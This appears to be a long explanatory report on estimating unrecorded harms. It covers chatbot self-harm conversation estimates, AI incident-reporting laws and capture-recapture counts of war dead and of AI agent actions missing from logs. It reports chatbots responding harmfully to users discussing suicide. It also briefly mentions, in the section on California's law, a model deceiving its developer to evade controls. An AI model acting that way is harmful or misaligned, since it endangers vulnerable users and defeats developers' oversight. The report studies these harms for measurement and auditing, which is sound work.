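To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They treated these as 95% ranges and simulated many combinations of values. By the paper's formulas, roughly 82% of the combinations are Mitigating and 14% Escalating. Because the combinations differ in direction, a further adjustment moves weight to Unclassifiable. The final weights are 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

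### How much of the estimate comes from outside

The 0.15% figure determines the estimated number of conversations but doesn't affect the fall in harm per exposure, because it multiplies both harm and exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's test results, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month. If use had been level throughout 2025, that year's harmful share would have been 40% instead of 33%. Outside data therefore affect the size of the improvement, but the evidence that there was any improvement comes from OpenAI itself.

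The incident databases do not provide an independent check either. When the model converted entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) into harms, the count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One concerned chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The other was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which does not establish that the chatbot responded badly to them.

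OpenAI's tests used what it called "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. If chatbots respond better in ordinary conversations, the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million overstate the harm. If the failure rate were one-tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. Harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.56 of its former level. The 0.56 figure would not hold if the newer models had improved mainly on the difficult cases.

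Other assumptions could make the totals too high or too low. The 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the monitoring question also includes people who seek help with self-harm, so the exposure estimate may be too low. A user may have several such conversations in one week, and a conversation that continues into a second week may be counted twice. The estimate also applies a ChatGPT figure from late 2025 to every chatbot and both years. By the end of 2025, about 40% of traffic went to other platforms, including persona-based ones popular with teenagers.

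The simulation behind the weights varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both, leaving harm per exposure almost unchanged, so the weights include some uncertainty that should cancel out. The factor of two for harm is also a rough judgement.

The method gives no trajectory for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate one for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, of which campaigners have documented about two a year. Seven US federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches over several years, but nobody has systematically counted the searches by state and local police, who conduct most of them.

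### Comparing reports without knowing exposure

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many cases they miss. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but only some of them do, and the regulator often lacks a reliable count of the people who took the drug. One common solution is the reporting odds ratio, which shows whether a particular harm is unusually common among the reports about one product. Suppose a database held 1,000 reports about chatbots:

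| | Reports of self-harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 170 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 760 |

The reporting odds ratio is (30 ÷ 170) ÷ (40 ÷ 760), or about 3.4. Its natural logarithm has a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/170 + 1/40 + 1/760), or about 0.26, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 5.5 for the ratio. Since the whole interval is above 1, a drug-safety analyst would treat the result as a signal that needs investigation.

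The ratio can be calculated without knowing how much each chatbot is used. If chatbot A had ten times as many users and ten times as many reports of each kind, the ratio would still be 3.4. It would also stay the same if people were more willing to report any kind of harm involving chatbot A, or to report self-harm involving any chatbot. Dai and colleagues' comparison of complaints, by contrast, required knowing each group's share of the people the system dealt with.

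Publicity about one harm from one product does not cancel out of the ratio. If a lawsuit had doubled the chance that self-harm cases involving chatbot A entered the database, there would have been only 15 such reports without it. The ratio would then have been 1.7, with an interval of 0.9 to 3.1, which is not a clear signal. An editor's decision to research one company's self-harm cases could have the same effect.

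The ratio also can't show how often a chatbot does harm, or whether it caused the reported harms. A chatbot that did every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals would have a ratio of 1, because its mix of harms would be the same. A very safe chatbot could have a high ratio for one kind of harm because it rarely did any other kind.

### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting could make counts less dependent on news coverage, but the main AI laws cover only some harms and do not require authorities to publish the reports. The definitions in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the information on who must report and who can see the results comes from Mengesha and colleagues.

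| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or from theft or alteration of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | No duty to publish |
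| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same incidents as in California | No duty to publish |

The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act take effect in stages. For high-risk systems, reports are due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These reports go to national authorities, while reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports into one count. California allows 15 days for reporting, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

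These definitions exclude much of what the incident databases record. The EU requires actual harm, so a near miss that would qualify for the AIID need not be officially reported. California includes one kind of event that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. But a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide fits none of the state's categories well.

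Researchers also disagree about which other countries require reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim had listed China and South Korea in November 2025. They may disagree partly about what counts as an incident, since China's rule requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government.

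A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of failures, even though the operators were actively monitoring those services. When a model's answer harms someone who never complains to the company, the company's monitors may have nothing to detect.

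## Capture-recapture: estimating the deaths that no list recorded

Incident databases and mandatory reports miss some harms. Capture-recapture can help estimate how many harms nobody recorded by using the overlap between incomplete lists. John Graunt used a similar idea to estimate London's population in 1661, according to Binette and Steorts's *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), and biologists later used it to count fish. They marked the fish in one catch, released them and checked how many were in the next catch. Researchers who study wars use lists of the dead instead of catches.

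### Two lists

Suppose that after a bombardment a hospital lists 600 dead and a charity lists 500, and that 200 names appear on both lists. The hospital recorded 200 of the charity's 500 names, or 40%. If it recorded the same share of all deaths, its 600 names are 40% of the total, which is therefore 600 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500. In general,

estimated total = (names on A × names on B) ÷ names on both

The two lists contain 900 different names, because 600 + 500 counts the shared 200 twice. The estimate therefore implies that 600 of the dead are on neither list and that the two lists have a combined recording probability of 60%.

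When the overlap is small, this formula tends to overestimate the total, and it gives no answer at all if the lists share no names. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count:

estimated total = (names on A + 1) × (names on B + 1) ÷ (names on both + 1) − 1

For the hospital and the charity, the correction gives 1,497, almost the same as the uncorrected estimate. For lists of 30 and 25 names that share only two, it lowers the estimate from 375 to 268. A third shared name would lower the corrected estimate to about 200, so even a corrected estimate is unreliable when there are very few matches.

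The usual 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 1,497 runs from about 1,370 to 1,630. It accounts for chance in which deaths each organisation recorded, but it assumes that the hospital and the charity worked independently.

### Lists that depend on each other

If the hospital passes some of its names to the charity, the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The hospital then seems to have recorded a larger share of the deaths than it did, and the estimated total is too low. If the charity instead looks for deaths that the hospital missed, the overlap is too small and the estimated total is too high. Both are cases of list dependence.

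The odds ratio θ measures this dependence. Of the 500 people on the charity's list, 200 are on the hospital's list and 300 are not, so the odds of being on the hospital's list are 200 to 300. Among everyone else who died, 400 are on the hospital's list and an unknown number are not. θ is the odds for people on the charity's list divided by the odds for everyone else. Solving for the unknown number gives

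number on neither list = θ × (only on A) × (only on B) ÷ (on both)

In the example this is θ × 400 × 300 ÷ 200, or 600 times θ.

| θ | Dependence | On neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Negative | 300 | 1,200 |
| 1 | None | 600 | 1,500 |
| 2 | Positive | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| 3 | Strongly positive | 1,800 | 2,700 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, so an analyst with only those lists cannot tell which row is right. Three of the four totals lie outside the confidence interval. Longer lists would narrow the interval relative to the total, but θ would still be unknown.

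Knowing how the lists were compiled can at least suggest the direction of the dependence between them. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* that people who seek medical care may be more likely to contact social services too. Severe cases of a disease tend to appear in both hospital records and death certificates, but clinics with separate catchment areas will share few patients.

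Sun and colleagues propose choosing a plausible range for the dependence and reporting the resulting range of totals. If θ is between 1 and 2, the total in the example is between 1,500 and 2,100, before allowing for chance. An analyst who knows only that θ is at least 1 can still use 1,500 as an approximate lower bound, which is more informative than the count of 900 names.

### Coverage, matching and unequal chances

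Capture-recapture also assumes a closed population, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it between lists. Deaths in a fixed area and period form a closed population, but the lists have to cover the same area and period. If each list includes weeks that the other leaves out, some names can never match, and the estimated total will be too high. Listing living people as dead also inflates the estimate.

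The estimate also depends on matching names correctly. If the analyst misses 20 of the 200 matches between the hospital and charity lists because names are spelled differently, the estimate rises from 1,500 to 1,667. Mistaking two people with the same name for one person lowers the estimate.

Finally, the simplest version assumes that everyone has the same chance of being on a given list. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, show what can happen when this is false, using an example of two regions with equal populations. People in region A have a 90% chance of being on list 1 and a 10% chance of being on list 2, while in region B the chances are reversed. Being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other.

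With 1,000 people in each region, each list would have about 1,000 names and the two would share about 180. The formula gives a total of 5,556, nearly three times the true 2,000. If people in region A instead had a 90% chance of appearing on each list and people in region B had a 10% chance, the lists would share 820 names and the estimate would be only 1,220. Estimating each region separately and adding the results gives the right total in both cases. But this works only if the analyst knows which characteristic affects the chance of being listed and the lists record it.

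Whether a death is recorded often depends on the size of the incident. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* covers 1,562 recorded incidents between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. It estimates that the records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, because small incidents are more likely to go unrecorded. A recording probability for deaths would therefore be wrong for incidents, and vice versa.

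### Three or more lists

A third list can provide some evidence about the dependence between the other two. Suppose a newspaper also publishes obituaries, and its list C overlaps with the hospital's list A and the charity's list B as follows:

| | On C | Not on C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 60 | 140 |
| Only on A | 120 | 280 |
| Only on B | 90 | 210 |
| On neither A nor B | 360 | Unknown |

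Among people with an obituary, the analyst can now count how many are on neither A nor B, and the odds ratio between A and B is (60 × 360) ÷ (120 × 90) = 2. If it is also 2 among people without an obituary, the number of people on no list is 2 × 280 × 210 ÷ 140 = 840. Adding the 1,260 people on at least one list gives a total of 2,100.

Researchers usually do this with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of the table as a sum of terms. For three lists there are eight possible terms: a constant, one for each list, one for the dependence within each pair, and one for all three lists together. But there are only seven known counts, so the analyst has to fix one term. The convention is to set the three-way term to zero, an assumption known as no highest-order interaction. With three lists, it means that the odds ratio between any two lists is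 the same for people on the remaining list as for people not on it. The number on no list is then

(only A × only B × only C × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

which again gives 840.

The seven counts don't support this assumption over the alternatives. If the odds ratio were 1 among people without an obituary, the total would be 1,680, and if it were 3, the total would be 2,520. Each version reproduces all seven counts exactly. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) stress that capture-recapture models in general can fit the data identically and still give arbitrarily different totals. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the identifying assumption.

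Researchers often also drop some of the pair terms, because a model with fewer terms gives a narrower interval. These restrictions can be tested against the data, but if they are wrong and the analyst keeps them, the estimated total can be badly biased. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore prefer to keep every term except the highest-order one.

Adding more lists also makes the identifying assumption harder to assess. With four lists, assuming no highest-order interaction means assuming that ratios of odds ratios are equal, and analysts will find it hard to judge from what they know about the lists whether that is likely. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think analysts who can't justify any identifying assumption for their data should not publish an estimate.

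### Two totals for Kosovo

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues test this on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between 20 March and 22 June 1999. The American Bar Association (ABA), Human Rights Watch (HRW) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each compiled a list from interviews with refugees. A fourth list came from exhumations for the international war crimes tribunal. Together the lists named 4,400 people.

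They first assumed that the ABA and HRW lists were independent. The two groups' researchers had made no overt effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses, and they had interviewed people in similar places. The ABA listed 1,528 people and HRW 685, with 108 on both, so the estimated total is 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, or about 9,691.

They then assumed no four-way interaction among the lists, as the original 2002 analysis of the data had. The total rose by three-quarters, to 16,941.

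| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ABA and HRW lists independent (θ = 1) | 9,691 | 8,074–11,308 |
| θ = 1.25 between ABA and HRW | 11,588 | 9,568–13,607 |
| θ = 1.43 between ABA and HRW | 12,942 | 10,636–15,249 |
| No highest-order interaction among four lists | 16,941 | 5,304–28,579 |

The middle rows allow for some positive dependence, which is plausible because HRW chose where to interview partly on the basis of reported abuses. θ would have to be almost 2 to reach 16,941, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that the dependence was that strong.

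The choice of lists matters as much as the choice of model. Applying the two-list formula to the other five pairs gives totals between about 5,460 and 7,240 deaths. If the ABA and HRW lists were independent, all the other pairs must be positively dependent. An analyst who had picked one of those pairs would have underestimated the total by at least a quarter.

Evidence from outside the four lists favours the lower total. Two surveys had estimated about 8,000 and 12,000 deaths, though the interval for the higher one extended to 18,300. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) also cites the Kosovo Memory Book, a register of the war's victims, which has 13,517 deaths for the whole of 1998–99. If that register is close to complete, the lower total of 9,691 is possible, but 16,941 civilians cannot have died in three months of the war.

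### Estimates that depend on a few matches

The UK's Home Office used capture-recapture to estimate that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in the country in 2013. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The lists came from local authorities, the police and the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, charities and the public. They named 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list. The Home Office relied on the overlaps from those 221 people to estimate the 7,000 to 10,000 potential victims on no list.

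Binette and Steorts recount that critics and supporters of such estimates have disagreed about their assumptions, stability and accuracy. Epidemiologists had almost the same argument in 1999, and the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up the method in the 1820s after a similar objection. Neither side can settle the dispute by comparing the estimates with the true number of victims, because nobody knows it.

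Binette and Steorts instead use a form of calibration that requires no new data. They take a part of the data whose size they know, such as one of the lists, treat it as the whole population, and check whether the overlaps with other lists recover its size. For example, the police and National Crime Agency list contains 1,169 people. Of these, 68 are also on the charities' list, 81 on the government list and five on both. The two-list formula gives 68 × 81 ÷ 5, or about 1,102, which is close to the truth. The same calculation does much worse for the other two lists:

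| List treated as the whole population | True size | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Police and National Crime Agency | 1,169 | 1,102 |
| Government bodies | 807 | 405 |
| Charities | 567 | 340 |

All three estimates depend on the same five people. With one fewer match, the estimate for the police list would have been 1,377, and with one more it would have been 918. Binette and Steorts test more elaborate models in this way, but the check is limited for any model because everyone on the police list had come to the attention of the police. Estimating their number accurately is weak evidence that a model can estimate the number of victims whom no organisation could reach.

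Dividing the dead by perpetrator leaves even fewer matches for each estimate. Suppose two lists contain 300 and 50 victims of one armed group and share five names. The estimated total is 3,000. With ten more matches, the estimate would be 1,000, so a few names can change which side seems to have killed more people.

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had this difficulty with the conflict of 1980–2000. In 2003 it estimated that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared, although its lists contained only about 24,000 names. It also concluded that the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path had killed more people than the state had. But most of the lists contained few of Shining Path's victims, so the commission's statisticians estimated Shining Path's total indirectly, using models that combined the victims of several perpetrators.

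In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón argued that this indirect method had distorted the results. He estimated each perpetrator's victims directly, got a total of about 48,000, and attributed more deaths to the state than to Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had worked on the original estimate, replied that Rendón's analysis was unsound and defended the commission's conclusion about Shining Path. The dispute is about how to fill in missing overlaps, and the original lists alone are not enough to resolve it.

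Das and colleagues have also applied their method to killings and disappearances by different groups in Peru. They assume that two of the lists are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics. This is more plausible than assuming independence for everyone, but an unrecorded characteristic, such as a family's fear of the army, could still make the lists dependent.

### Three lists of the dead in Gaza

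Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used capture-recapture while the war was still going on. They estimated deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 from three lists: one from the health ministry's hospital records, one from the ministry's online form for the public to report deaths, and one that the researchers compiled from obituaries on social media. They fitted several models that allowed for different dependencies between the lists, then averaged the results.

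The average estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate. The estimate is therefore about 70% above the official count, but *The Lancet*'s press release (Scimex, *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*) and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald mistakenly called it 41% higher. A total 41% higher would be about 53,400, which is below the study's interval.

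Different pairs of lists give very different estimates of total deaths. Brown (2025), in *Searching for High-Quality, Unbiased, Honest Statistical Research*, notes that the online form had 7,581 names and the obituaries 3,190, with 548 in common, which gives 44,130 deaths. The two pairs that include the hospital list give 52,034 and 79,686. Brown objects that all three figures lie outside the study's 95% interval. But each figure assumes that its two lists are independent, and since the figures differ so much, at least two of the pairs are probably dependent. The study's models allowed for dependence, so the average of their estimates need not match any of the three figures.

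Brown's criticism of the matching is stronger. Names may have several spellings, and some records were in Arabic and others in English, so the researchers could have missed matches. If they had missed 90 between the online form and the obituaries, the correct figure for that pair would be about 37,900, almost exactly the official count. The figures for the other pairs would still be higher unless those pairs also had many missed matches.

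Patrick Ball, now director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the study strong but thought it might understate the uncertainty. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he suggested reporting the full range of the models' estimates, from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths, instead of a single figure. Even the lowest estimate is about 9,600 above the official count. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, said in the same story that the study had convinced him the official count was too low, but that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested.

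### Comparison with a household survey

Spagat and colleagues then estimated Gaza's death toll without using these lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked one person in each to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and say what had happened to them since. The answers covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. The interviewers also asked about babies born since that date. Scaling the violent deaths up to Gaza's whole population gives an estimate of 75,200.

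| | Capture-recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Official count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Estimated deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Official count below the estimate by | 41% | 34.7% |
| Share of deaths in the official count, from the interval | 48%–68% | 57%–77% |

Dependence between lists can bias capture-recapture, and an unrepresentative sample can bias a survey, but neither problem affects the other method. Both methods would therefore be unlikely to show a large undercount if the ministry had exaggerated the number of deaths. However, the intervals are wide and the periods differ, so the agreement doesn't confirm the figure of 41%. It also doesn't show that the same models would work for another war.

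The two methods could also have missed some of the same deaths. When an entire family dies, nobody may be left to write an obituary or fill in the ministry's form, and the survey could not interview a household with no survivors. Jamaluddine and colleagues left out people reported missing, and the survey treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. If many of the missing were dead, both totals are too low.

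Spagat and colleagues criticise the capture-recapture study because two of its three lists, the hospital list and the online form, came from the health ministry, which makes the study less independent of the official figures. The models can allow for some dependence between these two lists. But if, for example, the ministry accepted the same false report into both, the false name would look like a well-documented death. The third list, the obituaries, is the shortest.

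*Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman, 2026) reports that the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin re-examined the survey's data and questioned whether its sample was representative. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths but, Zlochin wrote in The Jewish Chronicle, did only about 8% of the interviews. In one area the team found deaths in ten of 20 households, while another team found none a few buildings away.

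Spagat and colleagues had reported the unusual team themselves, explaining that it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without its interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), still above the official count of 49,090. Zlochin argues for leaving out a second team as well, because the households it visited were unusually small and had few children. He says leaving out both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to at most about 60,000, and puts the official count within the margin of error.

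Leaving out both teams would also weaken the agreement between the methods. The ministry would have recorded at least 82% of the deaths by the survey's estimate, against 59% by capture-recapture. But these teams found the most deaths, and if those deaths were real, leaving the teams out makes the survey's estimate of deaths too low.

The critics also suspect double counting, because the war split many households and two parts of a family might report the same death. In an earlier reply, reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, Spagat called this trivial, since both parts of a household were extremely unlikely to be in the sample. That does not fully answer the objection, because a split household has two chances of selection even if the interviewers visit only one part. This would inflate the death toll if households that had lost someone were more likely to split than others.

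### Applying a correction to later deaths

UN Women's *Invisible No More* uses the capture-recapture result for Gaza to correct a much later count. That study implies that the ministry had recorded 59% of deaths by June 2024, so UN Women multiplies the ministry's figures for the end of 2025 by 1 ÷ 0.59, or 1.69, and concludes that more than 38,000 women and girls had died. The survey's figures imply a factor of about 1.53, which would give about 34,500. For all deaths, the official count of 71,444 becomes about 120,700 with the first factor and about 109,400 with the second.

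Both calculations assume that the ministry's probability of recording a death stayed the same, but there are signs that it did not. The capture-recapture study, quoted in Airwars' *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, reported that in the first three weeks of the war, 75% of the people whose deaths Airwars had found in public sources were also on the ministry's list. The share was 54% for the obituaries that Jamaluddine and colleagues collected over the whole nine months. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups collected names, but the destruction of hospitals would also have made recording harder.

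Recording may have improved again later. Between the end of June 2024 and early January 2025, the official count rose by 11,213, while the survey's estimate is only 10,940 higher than the capture-recapture estimate. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the ministry missed nobody in those six months, and it may also have been adding deaths from earlier months. If it had previously missed those deaths, multiplying the later total by 1.69 counts some of them twice.

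UN Women supports its correction by citing agreement among three approaches it treats as independent: the capture-recapture study, the household survey, and a demographic model by Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*. But the demographic model divides reported deaths by an assumed reporting rate, and the researchers based their assumptions on earlier studies, including the capture-recapture one. Their estimate of about 78,000 deaths by the end of 2024 implies that the official count included about 58% of them. This is close to the 59% from capture-recapture, but the two estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the 59% was right.

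## Capture-recapture applied to AI records

Researchers who estimate war deaths can seldom check their estimates against the true total. Tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, allow this check because a researcher can record every action and hide the record from the estimation method. Theodoro (2026) did this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* to find out when capture-recapture can estimate the number of actions missing from all of an agent's logs. An auditor could use such an estimate as the agent's exposure.

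### A test with a known total

Theodoro counts any operation that changes the system's state or sends data out as an action. A hidden ledger recorded every action, but the estimation methods could use only three incomplete records: the activity log of the program running the agent, the access log of the software that received its requests, and the final state of the system, including any messages sent. The final state doesn't show actions that later ones overwrote or undid.

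For each of the five studies, Theodoro named the estimation method in advance and set a pass mark, requiring the 95% interval to contain the true count at least 90% of the time. Otherwise, someone who knew the true count could have waited for the results and picked whichever method came closest.

In the main test, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the two relays that carried log entries to storage and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The logs therefore lost entries in a real outage. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all three records.

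The chosen method combines the two logs into one list, uses the final state as the other, and applies the two-list formula. In an average run, the logs together held 277 actions and the final state showed 200, 167 of which were also in the logs. The formula gives 277 × 200 ÷ 167, or about 332, which matches the true average.

The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. The estimate was typically wrong by about four actions, while counting the different actions in the three records typically missed 22. Another method, which looked for gaps in the numbering of log entries, produced an interval that contained the true count in only 34 runs.

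Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 that failed technical checks, mostly around times when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was on battery power. If those runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%. The uncertainty range is 85.7% to 92.6%, so this result doesn't establish that the method meets the 90% mark. Twenty of the excluded runs had complete data, and the method's interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as successes would raise the result to 288 of 300.

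Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two logs were not independent, because every outage hit both. One missed 19% of actions and the other 30%, so if they had failed independently, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both, but 17% were. The logs therefore overlapped more than independent logs would have, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

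The final state worked well partly because of when the outages occurred. It showed 81% of the actions from the last fifth of a session but only 44% of those from the first fifth. Because the sessions in a run started at different times, each outage hit some sessions early and others late. As a result, the final state showed about 60% of the actions missing from the logs and about 60% of the logged actions. If the outages had removed exactly the first fifth of every session from the logs, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the lost actions.

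Theodoro also tested only one set-up. Each run drew 24 sessions from the same pool of 72, so the 277 results are not independent, and the true coverage is less certain than it appears.

### Failures without a warning

In the four earlier studies, agents worked through queues of office or IT tickets. Their logs were complete, and Theodoro then deleted entries in simulations. Four properties of the records made the method unreliable:

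| Property of the records | Coverage with it | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, IT tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A type of action that no log itemises | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Loss that depends on the action | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Coverage here is the share of simulations in which the 95% interval contained the true count. Inexact matching means pairing entries by what the action did instead of by an identifier, so two identical changes to a record can be mistaken for one. Duplicate entries lowered coverage even more than inexact matching did. When 5% of the entries appeared twice in all three records, coverage fell to 9.4%, despite exact identifiers.

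The itemising problem arose when the agent carried out many actions in a single batch. Both logs recorded the batch as one entry, but it had many entries in the ledger. Once Theodoro gave every action its own entry, coverage rose to 94.9%.

To test loss that depends on the action, the simulation made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that could not be seen in the final state. The intervals became only slightly wider, but fewer than one in five contained the true count. When such actions were 80% more likely to be lost, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions to about 1,900, which was too wide to be useful.

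Loss in blocks is easier to deal with. Widening the interval to reflect differences between sessions brought coverage back to 95.2% in a repeat of the simulation, and the main test used the same correction. The correction did not work when all three records of a session shared a loss rate that varied between sessions, and coverage was then at most 49.5%.

The output contained no warning of any of these failures. The method still returned an estimate and an interval, and most of the intervals looked normal. When no log itemised the batches, the intervals were more than eight times as wide as usual, but an auditor would need comparable logs without batches to recognise the difference.

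Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions:

1. No available counter numbers every action. If there is one, the auditor can read the total from it.
2. The auditor can match entries exactly across the records.
3. At least two logs itemise every type of action, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the final state is from the two logs.
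5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as likely to appear in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for loss in blocks.

The main test met all six conditions by design or by assumption, so it did not show how much each one matters. An auditor cannot tell from the estimate whether the conditions hold, and has to check them by examining how the system and its logs work.

### Why incident databases are poor candidates

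People outside a closed system lack the logs and design documents needed to check these conditions, but they have incident databases such as the AIID and the OECD's monitor. Nobody counts AI harms as they happen, so an estimate would be valuable. However, these two databases do not meet most of the other conditions.

The databases' main weakness is that they draw on much the same news. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms and the news reports 200 of them. Database A records 120 of the reported harms and database B records 100. If each selects independently from the news, they will share about 60, and the formula gives 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200. This estimate covers only the harms in the news and leaves out the other 800. A third database built from the same news would also miss them.

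A list from another kind of source could correct this. Suppose hospitals record 150 of the 1,000 harms, whether or not the news covers them. Databases A and B together contain 160 different harms, and about 24 of those will also be on the hospital list. The estimate is then 160 × 150 ÷ 24 = 1,000. This method matches Theodoro's main test, with the databases in place of the logs and the hospital list in place of the final state, and it has the same weakness. If harms that put someone in hospital were twice as likely as the average harm to enter the databases, 48 of the 160 would be on the hospital list and the estimate would be only 500.

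Other features of the databases reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. Only the AIID counts near misses as incidents, and the OECD's monitor has duplicate entries for old cases. Such a duplicate resembles what ecologists call a ghost, a misread genetic sample that looks like a new animal and is never caught again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked proof, notes that ghosts make population estimates too high. If database B contained 50 ghost entries, the estimate in the example would rise from 200 to 300. Because some errors lower the estimate and others raise it, an analyst can't treat it as a lower bound either.

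Composite entries violate the third condition. If one database has a single entry for thousands of wrongly banned users and the other lists a few of them individually, there is no correct way to match the entries one to one. Dates also make matching harder. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?*, the date a database gave an incident was typically 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days after. Two databases could therefore place the same harm in different years.

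Even after careful cleaning, there may be too few cases left to compare. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three OECD cases were also in the AIID, Chapman's corrected formula would give a total of 6. The total would be about 8 if two were, and 13 if only one was. Any of these totals would cover only the kind of case that reaches the news and would leave out almost all of the millions of harmful conversations estimated for that year.

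### Lists that would be more independent

Court filings, insurance claims, hospital records and complaints to regulators can record a harm without a journalist's involvement. Court filings are probably the least independent of the AI Incident Database (AIID), because lawsuits attract news coverage and the AIID accepts filings as sources. Insurance claims often stay private, but they cover only insured losses. Complaints to regulators include only harms that people blame on AI, sometimes wrongly.

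Hospital records can reveal road casualties that the police missed. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a New Zealand study that matched hospital and police records and found that the police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants who needed hospital treatment. In Scotland, the police had no record of 45% of the road casualties admitted to hospital. Hong Kong police recorded almost 60% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists. Comparable figures for AI harms would be much harder to obtain, because hospitals normally note that a patient was in a crash but have little reason to note that one had been talking to a chatbot.

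Mandatory reports could also serve as a separate list. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) divided the development of risk into phases, once using the AIID and once using the reports that California requires from driverless-car companies. The two sets of phases agreed hardly more often than chance, with a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AIID is therefore a poor substitute for the official reports. But the low score doesn't show that the lists are independent, because the crashes that companies report may also be the ones that make the news.

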